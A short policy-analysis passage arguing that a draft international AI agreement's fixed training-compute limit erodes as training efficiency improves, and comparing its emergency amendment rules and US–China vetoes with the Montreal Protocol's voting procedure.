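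Officials could weaken the draft agreement by leaving its limit on training unchanged. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 operations will, after two years, allow models that would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 at the start. The agreement's director-general may lower the limit in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedule by a two-thirds vote, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.
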